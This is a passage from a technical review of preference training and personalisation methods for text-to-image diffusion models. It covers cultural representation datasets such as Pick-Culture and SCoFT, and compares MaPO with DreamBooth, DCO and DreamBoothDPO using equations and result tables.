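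An override is useful to a studio that wants every image in its house style, but it is a fault in a general-purpose model. Training the style as a LoRA would let users switch it off, whereas Hong and colleagues changed the full denoising network in the Pick-Style experiment. Another option is to add AlignGuard's second loss term and use each pair twice. The cartoon would be the chosen image for a plain prompt, and the realistic image would be the chosen one for a prompt that asks for a photograph. Pick-Style already contains both images, so this would need only new prompts and reversed labels, but neither study tried it.

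## Cultural representation: Pick-Culture and SCoFT

Image models tend to draw something that looks American when a prompt names no country, and they often get details wrong or produce clichés when it does name one. Preference training could address either fault by marking culturally suitable images as chosen and the model's usual output as rejected. Pick-Culture, one of the datasets in the 2026 MaPO paper, is mostly used to test whether training can change the American default. SCoFT (Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning), a specialised method from 2024, is meant to improve the images for prompts that name a country.

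### Defaults and missed details

*Exposing Blindspots* generated images of six countries with five open models, using prompts such as "Modern chef in Kenya, photorealistic". It sorted the images into groups by visual similarity and compared how each country's images were spread over the groups. Images from prompts without a country were closest to the American ones, with a proximity score of 0.892. The models also made images of some countries on the same continent look alike, with scores of 0.888 for China and Korea and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria.

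Commercial systems have a similar default. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5 with 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each system received every scene once in English with no country named, then again for 31 combinations of language and place. In these systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. In all three, the rewritten prompts for the United States were the closest to those with no country, at a distance of 0.21 to 0.31. The distance reached 0.47 for prompts in Finnish about Finland. Some difference is expected because living rooms vary between countries, but the ranking shows that the systems treat the United States as the default.

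Models still make many errors when the prompt names the country. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) contains 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Four models generated 3,637 images from these prompts, and three people from the relevant country rated each image. The raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. In half of these cases they complained only about details the prompt stated, in 31% only about details it implied, and in 18% about both. For example, a prompt for a Hindu wedding implies a sacred fire and a priest even if it mentions neither. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about implied details, while those in Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil complained mostly about stated ones. Depending on the model, raters considered 10% to 16% of the images stereotypical.

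### Pick-Culture

Hong and colleagues built Pick-Culture in the same way as the 2026 versions of their safety and cartoon sets, then trained SDXL on increasing amounts of it. MaPO's score rose every time the training set doubled. Diffusion-DPO scored close to MaPO but improved more slowly, and supervised fine-tuning did not improve the model.

The score measures only a small part of culture. Hong and colleagues designed Pick-Culture to teach models the facial characteristics of East Asian people, and they describe success as producing those characteristics. But facial features are a demographic trait. A woman of Korean descent may live in Seoul or Los Angeles, and her face reveals little about what she eats, wears or celebrates. A model could therefore learn everything that Hong and colleagues describe and still put each person in an American kitchen. "East Asian" also groups together several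 countries that image models already confuse.

The test prompts were the same general ones as in the 2026 safety and cartoon tests, so most probably don't name a culture. For such a prompt, an East Asian face is no more correct than any other. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) defines cultural alignment as plausibility for the prompt rather than one fixed correct appearance. By that definition, replacing one default face with another is not an improvement in itself, though it could still be useful, for instance to a company whose customers are mostly in East Asia.

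The judges are a further weakness, apart from their double role as filter and evaluator, because similar models agree only weakly with people. Nayak and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings of how well an image matched its prompt. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer version of Hong and colleagues' other judge, and only 0.38 between human raters. GPT-4o's explanations also had little in common with the raters' complaints, with an average match of 2.19 out of 5. The Pick-Culture scores may be accurate about faces, since recognising a face is easier than noticing a missing priest, but they are weak evidence about anything else.

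Hong and colleagues don't explain why supervised fine-tuning failed. One plausible reason is that a face takes up little of most pictures, while the noise-prediction error is measured over the whole image. If the two images in a pair are otherwise similar, a preference loss largely cancels what they share and leaves the face as the main difference.

### SCoFT and the CCUB photographs

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) took their examples from people who knew the cultures. For each of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived in the country for at least five years. Each person supplied and captioned 20 to 30 images, either their own photographs or pictures from web searches. The dataset, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), covers nine categories, including architecture, food, clothing and religion, with both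 traditional and modern examples. It is small, with 134 to 189 images per country.

A model fine-tuned on so few images may simply memorise them. SCoFT therefore trains a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three additions to the ordinary supervised loss:

- The memorisation loss compares the model's noise predictions for a photograph under two captions, the contributor's detailed one and a plain automatic one. Keeping the predictions close stops the detailed caption from calling up that exact photograph.
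- The perceptual loss adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove it in 20 steps, and compares the result with the original. The comparison uses features from an image-recognition network, which depend more on objects than on exact colours.
- The contrastive loss also compares the result with images that the original model made.

The contrastive loss is

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(d(\hat{x}, x^+) - \lambda\, d(\hat{x}, x^-) + m,\; 0\big)\big]$$

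Here $\hat{x}$ is the image the model has just denoised, $x^+$ is the photograph, $x^-$ is an image from the original model, and $d$ is the distance between two images in feature space. Suppose λ is 1 and the margin $m$ is 0.2. If $\hat{x}$ lies 0.4 from the photograph and 0.3 from the original model's image, the loss is 0.3. Once training has changed these distances to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is zero and this example no longer affects the weights.

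The original model generates $x^-$ from the plain caption with a phrase such as "in Korea" added. ControlNet, an add-on that controls an image's layout, makes $x^-$ follow the photograph's depth map. The two pictures therefore have roughly the same poses and structure, and differ mostly in cultural detail. Each photograph gets five such counterexamples, and a filter removes any that look too much like the photograph.

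This is close to a preference pair, with the photograph as the chosen image and the model's own output as the rejected one. MaPO builds its pairs the same way when its data contain only target images. But Diffusion-DPO and MaPO increase the noise-prediction error on the rejected image, whereas SCoFT moves newly generated images away from it, so the network doesn't have to get worse at denoising anything. Each contrastive update requires a 20-step generation. To save memory, Liu and colleagues compute the gradient through only one of those steps. The first step worked best, and they conclude that cultural content is determined early in denoising.

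Nobody judged the pairs, either. The contributors chose the photographs, but SCoFT shares the MaPO recipe's assumption that the model's own output is worse.

In a survey, 51 participants from the five countries ranked images from four versions of the model, which gave 766 image comparisons. They ranked the images on how well they matched the description, how well they represented the culture, how stereotypical they were and how offensive. The table gives the range of average ranks over the four questions, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

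| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.98 to 3.09 |
| Supervised and memorisation losses | 2.56 to 2.66 |
| With the perceptual loss added | 2.30 to 2.35 |
| With the contrastive loss added as well | 1.78 to 1.91 |

The last step matters most here because it isolates the effect of the rejected images, with the photographs and other losses unchanged. Participants found the version with the contrastive loss less offensive than the one without it 62% of the time. The first round of fine-tuning had a similar effect, beating the original model 63% of the time. The consensus order was the same in every country except India, where the version without the contrastive loss came first. A second way of combining the Indian rankings put the full method first.

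Participants consistently preferred SCoFT, but the full method's CLIP score was slightly worse than the original model's (0.799 versus 0.813).

SCoFT's evidence is better than Pick-Culture's because members of each culture chose the examples and other members ranked the results. But Hong and colleagues did not compare MaPO with SCoFT, so their claim that MaPO matches or beats specialised methods is unsupported on this task. The comparison would be easy to set up, since the CCUB photographs and their counterexamples could also serve as MaPO's training pairs.

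### Changing the prompt

A less demanding remedy is to add information to the prompt. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks up an unfamiliar object, such as a *hangari* (a Korean utensil), on Wikipedia and the web. A language model adds the findings to the prompt, scores the new prompt on five criteria, including background information and visual detail, and revises it up to five times.

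In a survey, 66 people from eight countries judged 61% of the time that the image from the revised prompt matched the description better than the image from the original prompt. The gain was larger for objects that rarely appeared in the training captions of Stable Diffusion 2, the model used in the experiment. Adding the retrieved text without revising it made the match worse than adding nothing.

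Nayak and colleagues also used a language model to expand the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country, adding missing objects, family roles and settings. The average score from a GPT-4o judge rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some of that rise may be chance, because prompts chosen for their low scores often do better on a second attempt even when unchanged.

But rewriting prompts can add stereotypes. Urman and colleagues found that the language models in commercial systems insert the same few words whatever the subject. Between 77% and 96% of the rewritten prompts for Swiss and Nordic settings contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The models added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt.

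To check whether the rewriting caused stereotyped images, they gave original and rewritten prompts to two open models that do no rewriting of their own. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian images only with the rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models added *bindis* and *dhotis* even without rewriting. The test covered only four English-speaking settings. It also doesn't count against rewriting such as *Culture-TRIP*'s, which describes an object the user asked for, whereas the commercial systems add national symbols to unrelated scenes.

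### Amplifying what the network already knows

In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that text-to-image models often encode cultural knowledge but don't use it unless the prompt calls for it. They studied prompts in 15 languages that name an object but no culture. Their main measure is how often two vision-language models correctly identify, from the image alone, which of the 15 languages or regions it belongs to.

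For PEA-Diffusion, a multilingual model, the figure was 21.7% when the prompt named only the object and 35.6% when it also named the culture. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt and traced the difference to a few neurons in one layer of the text encoder. Switching those neurons off cut the score for prompts that named the culture to 7.7%, while switching off the same number at random left it at 33.0%. For prompts that named only the object, amplifying the neurons raised the score to 33.9%, and training a small module in that layer raised it to 36.6%, about the same as naming the culture in the prompt.

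The recognition score rewards images whose culture is easy to identify, and stereotyped images are among the easiest. Shi and colleagues tried to keep stereotypes out of their training images by accepting only cultural details that suited the scene and were common in real life, but the score can't distinguish such details from stereotypes. In a separate study, 50 experts in cultural studies gave the method 77.6 for cultural relevance, against 60.4 for the next best method. These ratings are better evidence than the recognition score, although an image can be relevant to a culture and still be a cliché.

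### A family dinner in India

Raters in the CulturalFrames study marked "family" and "meal" as badly drawn more often than most other words. For the prompt "a family eating dinner at home in India", a model might usually draw a large family in festival clothes, sitting on the ground outside a crumbling house. If a contributor supplies a photograph of two parents, a grandmother and a child at a table in a city flat, the two pictures become a preference pair.

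The pair can teach the model that the second picture suits the prompt better, but not the reason. The contributor may have objected only to the crumbling house, but the pictures also differ in clothes, furniture and family size, and training will favour all of these changes together. SCoFT reduces the differences by matching the layouts. Both pictures would then show people seated at a table, and they would differ mostly in the room, the clothes and the food.

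Members of the culture may also disagree about the details. Some Indian families eat at a table and others on the floor, and the food depends on region, religion and income. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) said image models handled India's majority culture better than its regional customs. One regional celebration, Rajwadi Holi, did not appear in the images.

Preference training can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of Indian raters prefer the table and 40% the floor, and the original model draws each equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The exact solution to the DPO objective multiplies the ratio of table to floor images by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. The model would then draw tables 60% of the time with β at 1, matching the share of raters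 who prefer them, but 98% of the time with β at 0.1. At the lower setting, a user who asked for four pictures would get four tables 93% of the time. Real training stops short of the exact solution but pushes in this direction. Replacing individual votes with the majority's choice makes the problem worse because it removes the minority's votes from the data.

*LIVS* (2025) suggests how common such uncertainty is. The project collected 35,510 judgements from community members on images of public spaces, using criteria such as inclusivity, and used the judgements to train SDXL with DPO. In later comparisons, 700 judgements favoured the trained model and 300 favoured the original, but about 1,100, or about half of the total, were neutral.

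### Replacing one stereotype with another

If every image of an Indian dinner is set in a tidy city flat, the images no longer show the crumbling house, but they also leave out rural families and people who eat on the floor. Each image may be accurate while the collection as a whole is misleading. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) draws on conversations with people in South Asia to make the related argument that factual correctness is not enough, because an image's meaning depends on the viewer and the context.

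SCoFT's results show some signs of this. Liu and colleagues observe that their training tends to make scenes look more modern, which they count as a reduction in stereotypes. It is one where the original model made a country look poor or stuck in the past, but it could also hide traditional ways of life that continue today. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of finding a consensus can treat a few well-informed minority views as random noise.

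One reply is that rejecting an image in a preference pair doesn't require choosing a single replacement for it. Contributors could pair the crumbling house with several preferred images, showing dinner at a table in a flat, on mats on a tiled floor and in a farmhouse courtyard, and the model could learn from all of them. This requires varied contributors, and five people can't cover a country the size of India. The training must also preserve the variety in their pictures. SCoFT's memorisation loss helps with this. It raised a measure of the differences between images for the same new prompt from 0.317 to 0.379.

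Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) suggested that a model could respond to a prompt with images from a range of cultural settings. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default, as long as it isn't always Western. A range works well for "a family dinner", where the user can choose, but it is less helpful to someone who needs one illustration and doesn't know the culture well enough to pick it.

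Disagreement can also be useful information. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which discusses the public-space experiment, treats neutral judgements as a possible reason for further discussion, different criteria or limits on the model's use. DPO cannot use neutral judgements because it needs one winner per pair.

None of these replies can be tested on single images. Nayak and colleagues generated one image per model for each prompt, and they note that this made it hard for raters to identify stereotypes, because a stereotype is a pattern across many images. If raters saw twenty images of Indian dinners side by side, they could tell whether the model had learned about family meals or only how to draw a table.

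## Personalisation: MaPO compared with DreamBooth and Direct Consistency Optimization

Personalisation teaches a model to draw a single subject, such as a user's own dog, whereas safety, style and cultural training change what it draws for many prompts. Personalisation has the greatest reference mismatch of the five tasks by Hong and colleagues' measure. It is also the only task on which they compared MaPO with specialised methods, so their claim that MaPO beats DreamBooth depends on these results.

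### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes the model on three to five photographs of the subject, all with the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word and "dog" is the class noun. Fine-tuning continues until the model associates the rare word with that particular dog. A user can then type "a [V] dog in the snow" to generate an image of that dog in a new setting.

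The word DreamBooth uses to identify a subject has to be rare, because the model would first have to unlearn the meaning of an ordinary word such as "special". A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem, since the text encoder may split it into single letters that already have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues instead search the encoder's vocabulary for rarely used tokens and combine up to three of them.

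The class noun lets the model use what it has already learned about the class, such as how dogs look from behind. In a test on five subjects, DINO image similarity was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When the caption used "can" for a backpack, the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks.

Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by fine-tuning every layer, but this has two side effects. If the subject is a dog, for example, the word "dog" gradually comes to mean that particular dog, and the model forgets how to draw others, a problem they call language drift. The subject's poses and viewpoints also narrow to those in the photographs.

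The prior-preservation loss counters both. Before training, the original model generates about 1,000 images from the prompt "a dog", and training mixes these with the photographs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the loss in terms of noise-prediction errors:

$$L_{\text{DB}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{subject}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t, c_{\text{class}})\rVert^2\Big]$$

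Here $x$ is a photograph with the prompt "a [V] dog", and $x'$ is a generated image with the prompt "a dog". The first term trains the model to reproduce the subject. The second applies supervised fine-tuning to the model's own earlier output, so that "a dog" still means dogs in general. Ruiz and colleagues set λ to 1. They trained Stable Diffusion for about 1,000 updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which took five minutes on one A100 processor.

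They tested the second term on 15 subjects with Imagen, Google's image model. It reduced the similarity between the subject and generated images of other members of its class, such as other dogs, from 0.664 to 0.493, so the class drifted much less. Images of the subject became slightly more varied, but their similarity to the photographs fell from 0.712 to 0.684.

The prior preservation loss has other drawbacks. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, on some datasets, it visibly lowers the quality of ordinary class images, which it is meant to protect. It also covers only one class. In *Preserve and Personalize*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) trained a small model on five clusters of points and then taught it a sixth. Prior preservation partly kept the one cluster it covered, but the model lost the other four. By the same reasoning, if a user wants "my dog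 in the snow", the loss helps preserve what the model learned about "dog" but not about "snow".

### Textual inversion

Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion in 2022. The method adds one new word to the text encoder's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to minimise the noise-prediction error on the photographs. The rest of the model stays unchanged, so training can't damage it or teach it to draw anything new. Training can only find the best description of the subject in terms the model already understands.

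Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion, using 30 subjects, 25 prompts per subject and four images per prompt. DreamBooth scored 0.668 on DINO similarity and 0.305 on CLIP text similarity, while textual inversion scored 0.569 and 0.255. In a study with 72 users, DreamBooth won 68% of comparisons on likeness and textual inversion won 22%, with the rest undecided. On matching the prompt, DreamBooth won 81% and textual inversion 12%. As a rough guide to scale, differences of about 0.1 in DINO and 0.05 in CLIP went with clear preferences among users.

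The methods can also work together, with training adjusting both the model's weights and the new word's embedding.

### Direct Consistency Optimization

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace prior preservation with a limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. If $e_\theta$ is the trained model's noise-prediction error on a photograph and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the DCO loss is

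$$L_{\text{DCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(e_\theta - e_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

The Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO) loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss without the rejected image. Its derivation follows DPO's, except that the reward is consistency with the photographs instead of human preference. In DPO, the term containing $Z$ cancels between the two images. DCO has only one image, so Lee and colleagues treat the term as a constant that doesn't affect training.

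The gradient shows what the reference model does:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DCO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(e_\theta - e_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\nabla e_\theta\big]$$

Each update is a supervised fine-tuning step whose size depends on how much the model has already improved. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1200 and β is 1,000, the value Lee and colleagues used. The factor σ, which scales the step, is 0.50 at the start, 0.27 when the error reaches 0.1190 and 0.05 when it reaches 0.1170. The model almost stops learning from a photograph once its error on that photograph is slightly lower than the reference model's. There is no rejected image, so the model can't lower the loss by increasing its error on one, as it can in Diffusion-DPO.

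This reduction in the gradients may restrain the model less in practice, because Lee and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and so offsets any reduction that affects all the photographs equally. Still, they found that DCO's noise predictions stayed closer to the original model's than DreamBooth's did, and closer still with a higher β.

Lee and colleagues also changed the captions. A short caption such as "a photo of [V] dog" doesn't mention the background, so the model may learn the background as part of the subject. After training on such captions, a model drew a dog on a couch when the prompt placed it on a lake. They used a vision-language model to help write fuller captions, so that the model would associate the couch with the word "couch" instead of with the dog. They also stopped using a rare word for [V], because a common choice, "sks", sometimes led the model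 to add guns to the picture (the SKS is a rifle). Instead they trained a new embedding that started as a copy of the class noun's.

In their SDXL experiments, every method used these captions and embeddings and a LoRA of the same rank on all 30 subjects. They argue that a single pair of scores can't rank personalisation methods, because a model that copies the photographs gets perfect image similarity, while one that has barely learned the subject can still follow prompts well. They therefore plotted image similarity against text similarity for images generated at several guidance strengths. A higher strength further amplifies the difference between the trained and original models' predictions.

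DCO's curve showed more likeness than DreamBooth's at the same level of text similarity. Prior preservation seemed only to move DreamBooth along its curve, towards better text similarity and less likeness. Twelve people then compared images from the different methods. The table shows how often they preferred DCO.

| DCO compared with | Likeness to the subject | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
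|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 55.1% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| DreamBooth with prior preservation | 81.9% | 58.0% | 63.0% |

DCO training takes about 1.3 times as long as DreamBooth without prior preservation, because each update also runs the reference model. DCO's optional special guidance doubles the time to generate an image.

### MaPO's result

The 2024 MaPO paper mentioned personalisation only as a likely use. For the 2026 version, Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on two subjects from the DreamBooth benchmark and compared three methods.

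| Measure | DreamBooth | DCO | MaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 image similarity | 84.69 | 89.12 | 89.51 |
| SigLIP text similarity | 61.60 | 70.45 | 73.60 |
| Aesthetics | 5.91 | 5.92 | 5.97 |

MaPO came first on all three measures, although the Aesthetics scores are almost equal. It beat DreamBooth by 4.82 points on image similarity and 12.00 on text similarity. DCO, which keeps a reference model and uses no rejected images, beat DreamBooth by 4.43 and 8.85 points. Most of MaPO's gain over DreamBooth is therefore possible without removing the reference model or using rejected images.

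MaPO leads DCO by 0.39 points on image similarity and 3.15 on text similarity. The table gives no spread, so it is unclear whether another training run would reverse the order. The comparison also uses only two subjects. If the methods were equally good, MaPO would beat DCO on both subjects one time in four by chance, and the averages don't show whether it won on both.

Hong and colleagues' image scores are surprisingly high. On the same 100-point scale, Lee and colleagues' DINOv2 scores for different versions of DreamBooth mostly lie between 42 and 64. Hong and colleagues call their measure "seed-wise" similarity but don't define the term in the main paper. If they compared outputs with the photographs, as Lee and colleagues did, their subjects or prompts must have been much easier, or their images stayed closer to the photographs. If they instead compared images that share a random seed,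 the score measures something other than similarity to the photographs.

Hong and colleagues conclude from these scores that MaPO reproduces the subject best, and they claim in their abstract that it outperforms specialised methods such as DreamBooth. They also suggest, more cautiously, that this task may not require a reference model, since MaPO is competitive with DCO. The table supports this suggestion much better than the general claim in the abstract.

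### Other possible causes of MaPO's lead

Hong and colleagues trained MaPO with techniques from DCO, including textual inversion and LoRA. They don't state in the main paper whether they also used these techniques for DreamBooth. Lee and colleagues found that learning an embedding improved likeness for all their baselines, and that fuller captions also improved every baseline. In Kim and colleagues' tests of DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised CLIP text similarity from 0.279 to 0.311 but lowered DINO similarity from 0.603 to 0.578.

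The main paper also doesn't specify whether the DreamBooth baseline used prior preservation, which can greatly affect text similarity. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, prior preservation raised DreamBooth's SigLIP score from 75.4 to 86.4 on prompts that changed the subject's setting or attributes, and from 46.8 to 85.1 on prompts that changed the style. The smaller gain, 11 points, is nearly as large as MaPO's 12-point lead.

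The values of β are another reason to doubt that preference training caused the lead. They ranged from 128 to 1,024, and large values weaken MaPO's preference term. At 1,024, even errors as low as 0.01 on the chosen image and 0.02 on the rejected one give that term an effective weight of about 0.0015, compared with 1 for the supervised term. Training then mostly minimises the ordinary noise-prediction error on the photographs, which is also DreamBooth's loss without prior preservation.

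Two methods with nearly the same loss should produce nearly the same model if everything else is equal. A 12-point gap therefore suggests that other parts of the training differed, unless the preference term strongly affected the noisiest steps, where errors can be even smaller. Such an effect is more plausible with β at 128 than at 1,024.

DreamBooth's prior preservation trains on the model's own pictures of dogs so that it can still generate other dogs. MaPO instead uses the model's own output as the rejected image in each pair, so training pushes the model away from such pictures, though only with the subject's prompt. A large β makes this push very small. But Hong and colleagues don't report whether the trained model could still generate other dogs, so their table would not show any such damage.

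### How much DreamBooth's own scores move

A comparison with DreamBooth also depends on how well its settings suit the task. Kim and colleagues ran DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two learning rates, using the full benchmark of 30 subjects. The last row shows their own method, which penalises moving the weights away from those of the original model.

| Method | Learning rate | DINO image similarity | CLIP text similarity |
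|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ (default) | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| DreamBooth | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.571 | 0.310 |
| With the weight penalty | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.639 | 0.298 |

Lowering DreamBooth's learning rate raised text similarity by 0.031 and reduced image similarity by 0.032. The change in text similarity is about three-fifths of the gap between DreamBooth and textual inversion in Ruiz and colleagues' study, where users strongly preferred DreamBooth. Kim and colleagues' method scores higher than the default DreamBooth on both measures, but compared with DreamBooth at the lower learning rate, it scores higher on image similarity and lower on text similarity.

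Training length has a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues halved the number of DreamBooth updates on SDXL, its SigLIP score on prompts about settings and attributes rose from 75.4 to 84.2, but likeness fell. Results also vary between studies. DreamBooth's DINO score on Stable Diffusion was 0.668 in Ruiz and colleagues' paper and 0.603 in Kim and colleagues', although both used the same benchmark and scoring network. The model version may explain some of this difference, but it is almost twice the gain Kim and colleagues report for their own method.

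These changes mostly trade likeness for text similarity, but MaPO beat DreamBooth on both, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the gap. Better captions and a learned embedding are more plausible explanations because they can improve one score without lowering the other.

Small differences in image-similarity scores may not match human judgement. Kim and colleagues tested IP-Adapter, which feeds a reference image into the model through a separate network instead of fine-tuning the model on each subject. It scored 0.630 on DINO, above DreamBooth's 0.603. But when 15 people chose which of four methods best preserved the subject's identity, they picked IP-Adapter 11% of the time and DreamBooth 33%. There are no human ratings to support MaPO's 0.39-point lead over DCO.

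### Reference models and severe mismatch

Hong and colleagues did not test Diffusion-DPO on personalisation, although they could have trained it on the same pairs as MaPO. Their personalisation results therefore can't show that MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO is greatest where mismatch is greatest.

The DCO result counts against the broader claim that any reference model is harmful under severe mismatch. DCO learned both subjects almost as well as MaPO while measuring every update against the original model. Kim and colleagues' weight penalty is further evidence. It adds the squared distance between the trained and original weights to the ordinary loss:

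$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big(\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{base},i}\big)^2$$

With LoRA on SDXL, the penalty raised DreamBooth's DINO score from 0.656 to 0.682, though CLIP text similarity fell from 0.310 to 0.301. Evidently, a model can learn a new subject while staying close to its starting point.

Hong and colleagues' argument could still hold in the narrower case of Diffusion-DPO. In DCO, the reference model only determines when the model being trained has learned enough from a photograph. In Diffusion-DPO, it also sets the starting point for comparing the chosen image with the rejected one, so a reference model that strongly favours ordinary dogs could weaken training before the new dog becomes the more likely image. Testing this would require training a model with Diffusion-DPO.

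### What a fair comparison would need

All 30 subjects are available, so there is little reason to use only two. Each method should have the same captions, learned embeddings and LoRA rank, and the same number of trials to find its best learning rate and training length. Researchers could choose these settings on ten subjects, then train several times on each of the other twenty and report the results and the spread between runs. Curves like Lee and colleagues' would show whether a method is better overall or has only traded likeness for text similarity.

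Four comparisons would separate the possible causes of MaPO's lead:

| Comparison, with all other settings equal | What it would show |
|---|---|
| MaPO against its supervised term alone | Whether the rejected images help |
| DCO against supervised fine-tuning | Whether the reference model helps |
| MaPO against Diffusion-DPO on the same pairs | Whether Diffusion-DPO's reference model hinders learning here |
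| MaPO against DreamBooth with prior preservation | Whether MaPO beats the full specialised method |

The first is the most informative and the easiest to run, since it only requires switching off one term. If the scores barely changed, MaPO's result would be due to supervised fine-tuning with good captions and a learned embedding.

Human raters should also see the photographs and judge likeness and agreement with the prompt separately. Images generated from the plain class prompt would show whether the model can still draw other dogs. Ruiz and colleagues' measure of class drift already tests this, and researchers could apply it to all of these methods without new data.

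## Preference training on top of personalised models: DreamBoothDPO and its alternatives

DreamBoothDPO first teaches a model its subject with DreamBooth or a similar method, then uses preference pairs to improve the personalised model, whereas MaPO uses preference pairs to teach the subject itself. A model that has learned one subject very well tends to neglect the rest of the prompt, and DreamBoothDPO's second stage is meant to correct this.

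### Likeness and the prompt

The tests of DreamBooth's learning rate and training length showed that the more closely images resemble the subject, the less closely they usually follow the prompt. The training photographs show the subject in only a few settings, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those settings along with the subject.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, traced part of this conflict to the cross-attention layers. They used textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 39 subjects and 25 prompts for each. When the prompt contained an ordinary word such as "dog", attention was spread fairly evenly over the words. When the learned word for the subject replaced it, that word received a median of 86% of the attention, and the words describing the scene shared less than 10%. Using up to five learned words for one subject made the images look more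 like the subject but follow the prompt less closely. DreamBooth also changes the network's weights, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

Their remedy works during generation. The model makes one noise prediction for the subject and another for the scene, each with its own strength, so the user can adjust the balance between them. DreamBoothDPO instead changes the balance through further training.

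### How DreamBoothDPO selects its pairs

A personalised model is inconsistent. Given the same prompt ten times, it may follow the prompt in some images and capture the subject better in others. Ayupov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *DreamBoothDPO*, use this variation to make preference pairs without human labels:

1. Personalise the model on the subject's photographs.
2. Generate ten images for each of 1,000 prompts that include the subject.
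3. Give each image two CLIP scores, one for its average similarity to the photographs and one for its similarity to the prompt.
4. Compare images made from the same prompt, and keep the pairs that show the right kind of improvement.
5. Train on these pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss.
6. Generate new images with the trained model and repeat the selection and training once.

The fourth step uses an angle. Let $\Delta_T$ be the chosen image's lead on the prompt score and $\Delta_I$ its lead on the likeness score. Then

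$$\alpha = \mathrm{atan2}(\Delta_I, \Delta_T)$$

At an angle of 0°, only the match with the prompt improves, and at 90°, only likeness improves. The prompt version of the method keeps pairs with angles from −20° to 70°, the mixed version from −10° to 80°, and the likeness version from 0° to 90°. The table applies these three versions to three invented pairs.

| Pair | Change in prompt score | Change in likeness score | Average change | Angle | Versions that keep it |
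|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 45° | All three |
| B | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −14° | Prompt only |
| C | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.03 | 112° | None |

A single score that averages prompt match and likeness gives all three pairs the same gain, so any threshold keeps or drops them together. A is the only pair in which both qualities improve, but B ranks above it when the prompt has more weight, and C does when likeness has more weight. B and C also pull the model in opposite directions. In Ayupov and colleagues' trials, the results of weighted scoring depended heavily on the weight, and raising the threshold made little difference.

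However, the angle does not measure the size of the improvement. A pair with gains of 0.0001 on both scores also lies at 45°, though a difference that small is probably noise.

The gains were much smaller with four images per prompt, which give only six possible pairs, than with ten, which give 45. Training for five or ten rounds further improved the match with the prompt but noticeably reduced likeness to the subject. Two rounds with 1,000 prompts matched a single round with 4,000.

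Both images in each pair come from the personalised model itself, so there is very little reference mismatch. This may be why Diffusion-DPO works here even with β at 5,000. Using only the model's own images also limits what the method can teach. For example, if none of the ten images shows the dog in a bath, no pair can reward the model for putting it there.

### Results on 30 subjects

Ayupov and colleagues tested the method on the 30 subjects of DreamBench, the DreamBooth benchmark. They personalised Stable Diffusion 2 with DreamBooth and, separately, with SVDiff, which trains far fewer parameters because it adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices. They personalised SDXL only with SVDiff, because full DreamBooth fine-tuning was too large for one processor.

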